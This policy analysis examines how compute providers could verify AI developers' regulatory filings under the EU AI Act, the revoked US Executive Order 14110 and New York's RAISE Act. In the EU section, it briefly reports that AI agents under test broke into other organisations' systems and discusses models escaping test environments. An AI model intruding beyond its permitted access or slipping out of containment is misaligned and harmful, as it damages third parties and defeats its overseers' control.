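At signing, a missing notice is not evidence that either developer has broken the rule. At the start and on day 14, it means that A has broken the rule but B has not. The two orders look identical to the compute provider because the developers differ only in what they knew and when, so a provider needs to see the developer's estimate and its date as well as the notice.

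Developer A might claim that it made its estimate only on the morning training began, which would move its deadline to day 14. The claim is hard to believe because the company ordered 10,000 chips three weeks earlier, but the provider cannot disprove it. For a run that the developer expected to exceed the threshold, the provider can be confident only after day 14 that a missing notice is overdue.

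If Developer B did not monitor its use, it might not know the run would cross the threshold until it did, on day 29. Its notice would then be due on day 43, almost two weeks after it had returned the chips. The provider can prevent this by warning the developer when its measured use is on course to cross the threshold, because the developer could then hardly claim not to know. A warning at half the threshold would come on day 15 and make the notice due by day 29.

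Newer chips leave less time. At the rates in the previous section, 10,000 GB200 GPUs working in 8-bit would complete the run in six days, so a developer that made its estimate on the first day could finish eight days before the two-week deadline. "Without delay" may require it to notify sooner, but the Act gives no shorter limit in days. With such fast clusters, a compute provider that wants to see a notice while it can still withhold the chips has to require one in the contract.

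### Runs that may never produce a model for the EU

The duty to notify depends on where the developer offers the model, not where the chips are. A developer in any country may have to notify for a run in Texas if it intends to offer the model in the EU. A run in Finland may not require notification if the model is only for customers outside the EU.

The Act is less clear about developers that have not decided whether to release a model, or want it only for their own use. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Read literally, this exclusion covers every new model during training, so a developer would never owe a notice before release. That reading would leave very little effect for Article 52, which requires a notice once the developer knows that a model will meet the condition,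 and for the recital, under which developers are expected to know this before training ends.

The Commission bases the duty to notify on what the developer intends. In its guidelines, it expected notices from developers that were training or planning systemic-risk models in August 2025 "with a view to placing the model on the market". Its FAQ similarly refers to models "to be placed on the EU market". This seems the best way to reconcile the provisions, but it makes the duty depend on a plan that the compute provider cannot see and that the developer can change. For example, a developer might say in March that its model is for American customers only, then release it in Europe in June.

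A developer that keeps a model in-house may still have to notify the Commission. The Commission treats a model as placed on the market if the developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. The duty might therefore apply to a developer that uses an unreleased model to run a service for European customers. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warns companies not to assume that in-house models are out of scope.

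If a developer clearly excludes its model from the EU market, but another company builds the model into a product and sells it there, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. This would normally happen after training, too late for a notification to help the company that supplied the compute.

In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Chinese legal commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (Huxiu, 2026) argues that the incidents exposed a gap in the Act, because its duties begin when a developer places a model on the market and these models were still in testing. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports doubts among legal experts about how far the Commission's powers reach.

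Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who has since given a partial answer. The official said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act will apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The official was talking about incidents and did not withdraw the guidelines' advice to notify before training. Still, a developer that had not notified could cite the remark in its defence, and no court has decided the point.

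"We do not plan to offer this model in the EU" can be a complete and lawful explanation for a missing notice. A compute provider can ask for that statement in writing but cannot check it during the training run.

### What a compute provider can look up

Article 52(6) requires the European Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date. A compute provider could check a complete list without asking anyone, but it is unclear whether the list exists. According to an unsigned web page, it contained three models in May 2026, but no known Commission source supports this. In April 2026, the Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which explains to developers how to submit a notice, did not mention a list. Article 52 sets no date for publishing one.

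Even a complete list would be a poor guide to whether a developer has notified. The Commission must protect trade secrets when it publishes the list, and a developer could reasonably argue that a model still in training is a trade secret. A model would also be missing if its developer had notified and then successfully contested the classification. A model could be on the list because its developer failed to notify and the Commission designated it, and an entry might refer to an earlier model from the same company. A compute provider could use the list to see which models the Commission classifies as systemic-risk models, which is useful when a customer wants to modify one of them, but could not use it to confirm that a developer had notified the Commission about a new run.

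The remaining source is the developer. At first, developers e-mailed the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, according to an earlier copy of the Commission's instructions in Sorbonne Université's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Developers must now use the EU SEND platform. The Commission says the platform ensures the confidentiality, integrity and authenticity of what they submit. The Commission's page does not mention a receipt and refers developers to separate technical guidance for details.

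A compute provider should not require a receipt before supplying compute until it knows what confirmation, if any, EU SEND gives the sender. A developer can keep a copy of its notice, which would show the provider the estimate and the method behind it but would not prove that the developer sent it.

The provider might instead ask the AI Office whether it has received a notice, but Article 52 gives third parties no right to an answer. In its guidelines, the Commission promises to keep data from its supervision of developers confidential under Article 78 of the Act, to protect trade secrets and other business information. The guidelines do not specify whether the fact that a company has notified is itself confidential, or whether the AI Office could confirm it with the developer's consent. That fact can be commercially sensitive because it reveals that the company is training a very large model.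 A provider is therefore unlikely to get an answer unless regulators set up a query service.

The Commission seems unlikely to tell a cloud company about a rival's plans, since it has been reluctant to disclose less sensitive facts about products already on the market. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Commission declined to say which versions of the models involved in the summer's incidents were available in the EU.

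Another EU register is easy to confuse with the Article 52 list. The European Commission's general FAQ on the Act explains that companies must enter high-risk AI systems, such as certain systems for recruitment or law enforcement, in an EU database. These are finished systems with a particular use, and their makers may have built them on someone else's model. A number from this database therefore doesn't show a compute provider whether a customer has given any notice required for its training run. The customer could have several entries and still need to give notice, or have none and be fully compliant.

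### Enforcement since August 2026

The duty to notify has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers for ignoring it until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, require changes, and restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A small developer's maximum fine is about the cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run at $2 per chip-hour, and a large developer's is many times higher.

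The AI Office soon used its power to request information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Huxiu, the Commission confirmed the requests on 29 August. Mätzler is more likely to be right about when they were sent, because his firm represents developers before the AI Office.

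Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first went to developers of some of the most advanced models and concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The second set is more interesting for a compute provider because it shows the AI Office pursuing companies over a missing document. But a missing notification is harder to spot than a missing public summary, because the AI Office first has to learn that the training run exists.

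The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but in October its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that they included OpenAI and Anthropic (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes an investigation of both companies over the agents that hacked outside organisations. It also describes the same doubt about whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. If the dispute reaches the Court of Justice, the court's ruling could also help settle whether a developer must give notice before it releases anything.

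None of these reports mentions action against a developer for failing to notify. Every developer that had to notify may have done so, or the AI Office may not know about those that did not. Compute providers could help the office find out about them. Mätzler reports that the office has opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool, but the office has published no case that would show compute providers when the Commission considers a notice late.

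## Checking a report under US Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report planned large training runs to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so compute providers no longer have such a report to check. The scheme is still useful as a design because it dealt with the timing of a check more directly than the EU's AI Act does. A companion proposal on cloud companies' foreign customers went further and would have given compute providers duties of their own. Part of that proposal may still have a legal basis.

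### Who had to report

Section 4.2 of the order, published in the Federal Register (2023), told the Secretary of Commerce to impose two duties within 90 days. One applied to companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to. These are models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or could easily be modified to do so. One of the order's examples of such a task is helping non-experts design biological weapons.

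These companies had to tell the government about their current and planned training and how they protected it from attack. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights (its learned parameters), how they secured the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities.

Until Commerce set its own criteria, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences, such as DNA. On 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, a language model would reach its threshold in 292 days and a biological model in about seven hours. A developer that leased those chips for a month would have had to report a DNA model but not a language model. The compute provider cannot see the training data, so it could not have known which kind of model the order was for.

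The other duty required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its existence, location and computing power. A cluster qualified if its machines were in one data centre, had network connections of over 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision or 50,000 at 8-bit, and the order did not specify which precision to use. A compute provider that built such a cluster had to report it even if it never trained a model, but the order did not specifically require it to name its customers.

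### A law for collecting information

The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President collect information from companies to assess whether US industry can support the national defence. Commerce argued in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that makers of military equipment, satellites and cybersecurity software already use AI, so the government needs to know which companies are building the most capable models and whether those models are reliable and secure enough for defence work.

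This gave Commerce a power to ask questions, and the scheme was accordingly a notification rather than a licence.

On 26 January 2024, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The proposed rule, published on 11 September 2024, would have replaced the survey with regular reports.

### Reports on the next six months

Under the proposed rule, a US company would have to e-mail the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in any quarter when it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to start one within six months. The same would apply to acquiring a large computing cluster. BIS is the part of the Commerce Department that also administers export controls. Notices would be due on the 15th of January, April, July and October, so one sent on 15 April would cover plans up to 15 October. BIS would reply with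 detailed questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. After sending a notice, a company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this each quarter until it had done so seven times in a row. BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

The order's reporting duty would have suited a check before training much better than a registry of finished models. Unlike the EU duty, it would not have depended on where, or whether, the developer meant to offer the model.

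Because notices were due on fixed dates, a developer could still plan and finish a run between two of them. Suppose a developer plans to train on 100,000 H100s from 1 September, which at 40% utilisation takes 29 days to reach 10^26 operations. If it decides on the run in March, it has to include the run in its April notice, and a compute provider could reasonably expect to see that notice before September. If it decides on 20 July, its first notice is due on 15 October, about two weeks after the run has finished. Any run planned at least three months ahead would have appeared in a notice before it began. Most runs of this size would probably have been planned that early, because developers have to reserve the chips in advance, but a missing notice would not have proved a breach.

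The order applied the threshold to the computation used to train a model, while Commerce's proposed rule applied it to a "training run", defined as any process by which a model learns from data. Read literally, the proposed rule would let a developer use 6 × 10^25 operations on a model's initial training and another 6 × 10^25 on later reinforcement learning, and report neither. A compute provider would have found a single run easier to measure than all of a model's training, but the developer would have had some freedom to decide where one run ended and the next began.

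For clusters, the proposal raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre. It left out biological models, which BIS planned to cover in a separate survey.

### Why a compute provider could not have looked up a report

The Defense Production Act allowed Commerce to demand the reports without new legislation, but it also made them nearly useless to anyone outside the government. Section 705 prohibits the government from disclosing what it collects in this way unless the President decides that withholding it would harm the national defence. Commerce promised to treat everything companies submitted under the rule as confidential. It proposed no public list of developers or runs, no certificate and no query service, so a provider could not have asked BIS whether a customer had reported.

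The developer could still have shown the provider its own e-mail, since the proposed rule did not forbid this and the confidentiality provisions exist largely to protect the developer's business. Because BIS was to answer each notice with questions, the developer would also have had a reply from the regulator to show, which an EU developer may not have. But the questions would have covered security measures and dangerous capabilities, so the developer would have wanted to remove nearly everything except the date and the sender. The redacted reply would have shown only that BIS had received some notice from this customer. To find out whether the notice covered the run being ordered, the provider would have had to compare the planned activities in the notice with the order.

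### What the revocation ended

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, according to a note in the U.S. Code. The reporting rule was still a proposal then and had never bound anyone. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as not finalised in April 2026 in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, though the entry's summary relies on a text from November 2024.

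An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so the revocation left the Defense Production Act unchanged. Besides Order 14110, the proposed rule cited the Act and an older order delegating the President's powers. A future president could therefore ask for similar reports without new legislation, as long as Congress keeps the Act in force. The same confidentiality would apply to those reports.

It is not publicly known what Commerce did with the answers to its 2024 survey. The answers presumably remain confidential, since the Act, not the revoked order, protects them. A developer may still have a copy of its answers, but they don't help with a run it is planning in October 2026.

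### The proposal on cloud companies' foreign customers

Under the reporting rule, developers were to report on themselves. Eight months earlier, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had proposed in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) that cloud companies report on their foreign customers. The proposal applied to US companies that rent out computing power, including US resellers. Its three parts were identity checks, reports of large training runs, and powers to restrict accounts.

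For the identity checks, a provider would collect every prospective customer's name, address, payment details, e-mail address, telephone number and IP addresses. It would use these to work out which customers were foreign, then verify the identity of each foreign customer and of anyone who owned at least 25% of that customer or had substantial control over it. Each provider could design its own procedure, but would have to specify when it would refuse to open an account, or close an existing one, because it could not verify the customer. It would keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used.

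The second part was the most relevant to status checks. A provider would have to report to Commerce within 15 days if it knew of a transaction with a foreign person that resulted, or could result, in the training of a large model capable of assisting cyber attacks. Commerce was to publish the technical criteria for such models. Until then, the order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations per second.

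The report would have given the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the type of chip, and the customer's measures for protecting model weights. Providers usually don't know most of this when they take an order, so they would have had to ask the customer. In effect, the proposal would have made providers obtain the declaration that a status check needs.

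BIS gave examples of what would count. In one, a foreign company signs an agreement to train a qualifying model on a US provider's infrastructure. If the company signed three weeks before training began, and the 15 days ran from the signing, the report would be due six days before the start. In another, a US company invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in cloud credits, which it has reason to believe the developer will use for a large run. In a third, a job is too small to count at first but grows after training has started.

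A provider could not have avoided the duty by asking no questions, because BIS defined "knowledge" to include awareness that something was highly probable, and would infer knowledge if a provider wilfully avoided the facts. The maximum civil penalty was the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. For a run of 10^26 operations on H100s at $2 per chip-hour, twice the value is about $280 million.

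Yet the proposal would not have required a provider to check whether its customer had reported to a regulator, and the two Commerce proposals barely overlapped. A US developer would have had to report its own run. For a foreign developer, the provider would have filed the report, and there would normally have been no report from the developer to check. The provider would not have had to withhold the chips after reporting.

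The exception was for foreign resellers, companies abroad that rent US computing power and rent it out again. They would have had to report their own customers' large runs to the US provider, which would pass the reports to Commerce. If the provider found that a reseller was not complying, it would have to notify the reseller and ask for written evidence that it had complied or corrected the problem. If the reseller still did not comply, the provider would have to suspend its service until it gave adequate assurances. Of the federal proposals, this comes closest to making compute conditional on a customer's regulatory compliance. The order of the steps is sensible because a reseller that made an honest mistake could correct it before losing service.

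### Restricting accounts

The powers in the third part would have been of little use against an unregistered developer. The Secretary of Commerce could have prohibited or set conditions on accounts from a particular country or those of a particular foreign person, but only after finding a link to malicious cyber activity, and failing to register a model would not have been enough. Providers would also have had at least 180 days to put a restriction into effect, so a one-month training run could have finished well before the deadline.

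When the Commerce Department first asked for comments on identity checks in 2021, some respondents objected to the cost. Some thought capable attackers would evade the checks, and others warned that the threat of restrictions would drive foreign customers to providers abroad. Under the proposal, a US provider's foreign subsidiary did not count as a US provider, so using one was an easier way to avoid the checks.

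In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called the identity checks an important step despite their limitations. But they advised BIS not to start the reports on AI training until it had persuaded allies to adopt matching rules. This seems right to me for any check that a customer can avoid by changing supplier. A foreign developer planning a $140 million training run has good reason to compare jurisdictions.

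### Whether the cloud proposal is in force

The Commerce Department's proposed know-your-customer rule for AI cloud providers is not in force, and a compute provider should be wary of any compliance guide that describes it as a current duty. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* listed it as proposed but not enacted in May 2026, although that entry relies on a text from March 2025. Commerce does not appear to have published a final rule or a formal withdrawal. Any final rule would have to appear in the Federal Register, so a provider can check there.

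The proposal's reports on AI training and duties concerning foreign resellers came from Order 14110 and lost their basis when President Trump revoked it. The identity checks and the powers to restrict accounts came from Executive Order 13984, which Trump had issued on 19 January 2021, at the end of his first term. A presidential message to Congress in 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Taking Additional Steps With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, still cited that order as part of the national emergency over cyber attacks. Commerce could probably still finish those two parts. Providers would then have to identify their foreign customers but would not have to find out what those customers were training.

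In March 2026, the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required US approval for exports of AI chips to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). That rule was separate from the cloud proposal, and its withdrawal does not determine what happens to the proposal.

### Export controls and the duty to ask

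Export controls are the federal rules most likely to make a US compute provider ask about a training run today. In May 2025, Commerce rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of worldwide controls on chips and model weights, two days before it was due to take effect (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). At the same time, it issued three guidance documents on the use of advanced chips to train AI models, the diversion of chips to forbidden buyers, and China's own advanced chips (Akin Gump, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*).

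The most relevant document here, the one on training, warns that a company may need a licence, or face penalties, if it knows that someone will use the chips it exports or transfers to train AI models, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule*. The warning does not apply to all AI training, because it is based on "catch-all" controls, which cover otherwise permitted goods when they are destined for a prohibited use or user. These controls mainly target weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence, and China is the main concern for AI chips.

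According to BIS, the export rules define "knowledge" in much the same way as the cloud proposal. A provider that suspects a prohibited use and deliberately does not ask about it therefore takes a legal risk. It has good reason to find out where the customer is headquartered, who the customer is training the model for and what the model will be used for.

These questions overlap with those in a status check but have a different purpose. A developer could notify the European Commission on time and still be a customer that a US company is not allowed to supply, while a developer that has never registered with anyone may raise no export-control concern. Any export licence authorises the company supplying the chips, so an AI developer would not normally have one to show.

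### The federal position in October 2026

No federal measure now in force appears to create a register of AI developers or require compute providers to check one. The administration has preferred voluntary arrangements. The most detailed is Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on sharing models with federal evaluators. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to examine certain models before releasing them to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

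A compute provider could not base a check on this order. The review is voluntary, so a developer that stays out of it has broken no rule. A provider also cannot determine for itself which models are covered, because a classified benchmarking process selects them by measuring their cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service points out that the voluntary design leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part.

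The government has intervened against a particular model even without a register. According to the same analysis, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. But this kind of intervention comes after training, so it gives a provider no record to check before supplying compute.

Congress has considered mandatory rules. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service described a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, that would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, with provisions on transparency and security testing for frontier models. Its account doesn't mention a register of developers or a duty on compute providers in either text. If Congress passed the evaluation requirement, a provider hosting a finished model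 might be able to ask for the results, but a developer would have no results to show before training.

The latest federal measure is the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now SpaceXAI). It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. News reports of its terms mention no register and no checks on customers. The compute providers Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle did not sign it.

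## Checking filings under US state laws

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires a public list of large AI developers that have filed with a regulator. Federal law requires no such list. A compute provider will be able to look up a customer by name, but the list will cover companies rather than training runs, and a new developer planning a very large run may lawfully be missing from it.

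Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 but objected in an accompanying memorandum that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments replaced the original text entirely, so a summary written in 2025 may be wrong about the current duties.

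### Who has to file in New York

Under the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train such a model and has used, or intends to use, that much computing power. Only "large" frontier developers have to file, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year.

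Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026) forbids large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, even in part, without a current disclosure statement. They must also pay their share of the regulator's costs. The section is stricter than the EU's duty to notify because it makes training without a filing itself unlawful. However, it does not create a licence, since it contains no approval step and a developer can begin once it has filed and paid.

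The penalty for not filing is small. After notice and a hearing, the regulator can impose $1,000 for each day without a filing, plus any unpaid costs. A developer that filed on the last day of a 29-day training run of 10^26 FLOP, costing $140 million, would owe a penalty of only $29,000.

The Attorney General can seek much larger penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, if a large developer fails to "publish or transmit" a required document. That wording, from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, could cover a missing disclosure statement, but the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* treats the two penalties as distinct. A state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would act against companies that did not register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

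The Act does not require a company to file merely because it supplies computing power. A hyperscaler that also trains its own frontier models would have to file as a developer.

### What the New York list would show

The disclosure statement gives the developer's identity, every name it does business under, the addresses of its main office and each New York office, and three contacts. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or did in the past five years. A publicly traded developer lists only owners of 50% or more.

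The developer's statement would help a compute provider with the identity checks that Egan and Heim proposed, but it contains nothing about models, chips or planned runs. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if a frontier model changes owners or the reported information changes materially. Starting another training run does not change the reported information, so a developer that files in January 2027 could train ten new models by the end of 2028 under the same statement.

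New York may be able to fix this without new legislation. The statement must contain whatever information the regulator requires. The regulator is part of the Department of Financial Services, which Davis Wright Tremaine describes as having broad rulemaking powers. The department could ask developers to report planned runs, although it would then have to decide how much of that information to publish.

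Section 1428 requires the regulator to publish a list of developers that have filed. The published list must leave out the contacts, but the law does not specify whether it should include the owners, the filing date or the renewal deadline. It also does not require the list to show whether a developer has paid its share of the costs. A provider could not tell from a list of names alone whether a statement was current, so it should also ask the customer for a dated copy.

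New York opened its online filing portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and large developers have until 1 January to register. It is unclear whether the regulator has published any names yet, and section 1428 does not take effect until that date. A provider therefore can't treat a missing name as a breach in November 2026. From January, a provider could reasonably ask why an established developer that sells its models in New York is not listed.

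The first entries may take a while to appear. The regulator, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), is new, and WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported its first full-time appointment only in September. If a customer says it has filed but is not on the list, a provider should ask for a copy of the filing before assuming that the customer is lying.

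### Large runs that need no filing

A new developer can plan a run above 10^26 FLOP without having to file in New York. Under the Act, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a frontier model, so one that has never trained such a model is not yet a frontier developer when it orders the chips. Even after training starts, it has to file only if its revenue is high enough.

Suppose several customers each plan a run of this size for October 2027, and all but the last intend to offer the finished model in New York.

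| Customer | Filing required before the run? |
|---|---|
| Established developer with $20 billion in revenue in 2026 and frontier models already on sale in New York | Yes, since 1 January 2027 |
| New developer with $5 billion from investors and $50 million in revenue in 2026 | No |
| Developer with $300 million in revenue in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 | No, but it would need one from 1 January 2028 |
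| Bank with $20 billion in revenue, training its first frontier model in New York | Yes, by the first day of training |
| The same bank, developing the model in Texas and using it only there | Probably not |

The new developer with $5 billion from investors is the most important case. It can easily afford a $140 million training run, and a provider has more reason to ask questions about it than about a company whose previous models are well known. Yet its absence from the list would show only that it had little revenue in 2026. This would not hold if a large company controlled the developer, because affiliates' revenue counts too.

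The bank can order chips in July without having filed a statement, but it needs one when training begins. A provider that checked only at signing would find no statement and have no grounds for complaint, so it would have to check again just before switching on the cluster.

The Act is better read as counting a planned frontier model from the start of training, because its definition of a frontier developer covers companies that have started training and intend to use more than 10^26 operations. The bank might object that it has no frontier model, and so no duty, until the run crosses that threshold, because the Act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. No court appears to have settled the question.

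Whether the Act applies in the Texas example depends on where the company works on and uses the model. The Act covers models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and the National Law Review notes that having headquarters elsewhere does not exempt a company. If the bank had engineers working on the model in Manhattan, that might count as developing it partly in New York, even with all the chips in Texas. A provider knows where the chips are but may not know where the engineers work.

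Further training adds another gap. New York counts the original training together with any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning the developer later applies. A developer that has used 9 × 10^25 operations on its own model crosses the threshold if it adds 2 × 10^25. If a different company downloads the model and does the same extra work, the finished model has had just as much training, but that company has used only 2 × 10^25 operations itself, so it seems to fall outside the definition of a frontier developer. New York has no equivalent of the EU's one-third rule for such modifications.

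### Regulating companies instead of models

The Act combines a threshold for models with one for companies, and its filing concerns the company. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for going further, by applying frontier AI rules based on the developer's characteristics, such as its annual spending on computing power or AI research, instead of the computation used to train a particular model.

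They object to compute thresholds mainly because training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by using more computation on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics. Yet it almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, so a threshold high enough to exclude ordinary models would not have covered it.

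Thresholds are also hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the computation used to create synthetic training data, or count work twice when a run fails and restarts from an earlier point. Two states could set the same threshold but answer these questions differently, so a model could be covered in one state and not in the other. Developers would also have reason to keep their models just below the threshold, and regulators would have to conduct audits to detect this. Much of this matters less under a company-based rule, because a company does not leave the scheme by making its next model slightly smaller.

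They also argue that some risks come from the company as a whole. For example, an employee might sabotage a safety system, or someone might steal a secret training method that isn't specific to any one model.

This is a strong case for choosing which companies to supervise, but a weaker one for deciding whether a particular run may start. A compute provider can check whether a company is on a list without estimating the size of a run, which suits contracts lasting many years. But once the company is on the list, the provider learns nothing more by checking the list again before each run.

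Revenue is also a poor way to identify new developers. A test based on spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, would be better, since a developer must pay for a large run whether or not it has customers. But last year's spending could be low for a company about to train its first frontier model. If the law counted money committed for the coming year, a single lease could make the company subject to the rules before training began. The provider would know the value of that lease, but not what the developer had agreed to pay other suppliers.

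### What a provider could check in California and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, does not appear to require registration. The Paypers lists published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections and incident reports among the act's requirements, but no register. Jones Walker notes that California gives oversight to its Office of Emergency Services. California and New York both set the revenue threshold for large developers at $500 million, according to Davis Polk, so a well-funded developer with little revenue falls outside the stricter duties in both states.

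A provider could instead check whether a customer has published a frontier AI framework. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York and California require identical frameworks. A large developer must describe how it assesses catastrophic risks, protects unreleased model weights, decides whether to deploy a model and handles the risks of using its models internally. The developer must follow the framework and review it at least once a year.

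The framework is useful because a provider can read it before training starts. If an established customer has not published one, the provider can ask why. A published framework contains public commitments that New York and California can penalise the developer for breaking. But it does not show that a regulator has received a filing or that the developer has mentioned the planned run to anyone. A company outside the law can also publish a framework, and a covered developer can remove trade secrets and sensitive security information from its published version.

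Transparency reports on particular models are less useful for checking a training run, because a developer doesn't have to publish one until it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A report on an earlier model can help the provider establish that the customer is already a frontier developer. If the provider is about to host the finished model, it can reasonably ask for the new report.

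Large developers also send New York summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. These could reveal something about a model before release, but the Act exempts them from the state's public-records law and requires DIGIT to restrict access even among its own staff. A compute provider could see a summary only if the developer shared it.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent audits, apparently every year from 2028. Available accounts of the law mention no register that a provider could consult. An audit can show whether a company has followed its safety procedures, which is more than a New York filing shows. But it would still assess past conduct, and a new developer planning its first run would have no audit to show. An earlier version of the RAISE Act also required annual audits, as Mondaq describes,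 but the amended text does not.

John Bailey supports the states' emphasis on disclosure in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), arguing that AI changes too quickly for prescriptive rules to keep up. Most of the disclosures, however, describe a company's general practices or its finished models, so for a provider they are a poor substitute for notice of a particular run.

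### The duty on compute providers that California dropped

California came close to requiring compute providers to question their customers. In 2024, its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. The definition of a computing cluster set out by the California Senate Judiciary Committee used the same network speed and capacity as Executive Order 14110. Whoever operated such a cluster would have needed written procedures for any customer using enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. The procedures had these steps:

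1. Identify the customer, its means of payment and its purpose in using the cluster.
2. Assess whether it intended to train a covered model.
3. Check the information and repeat the assessment before each further use on that scale.
4. Keep records and provide them to the Attorney General on request.
5. Be able to shut down promptly any computing power the customer was using to train or run models.

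The California Legislature's summary of the bill emphasizes the assessment of the customer's intentions. The State Assembly's analysis calls the whole clause a "know your customer" requirement. Like the federal proposal on cloud companies, the clause would have required the provider to obtain a declaration for each very large order.

The bill would also have required a developer to publish a safety and security protocol, and send a copy to the Attorney General, before starting to train a covered model. The clause did not require operators to check for the protocol, but an operator that had just learned of a customer's plans could easily have looked it up. Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act provides such a clear sequence.

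Because the minimum cluster size was about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, a developer could have completed a 10^26 FLOP run on 20,000 H100s in about five months, and the operator would have had no duty to ask about it.

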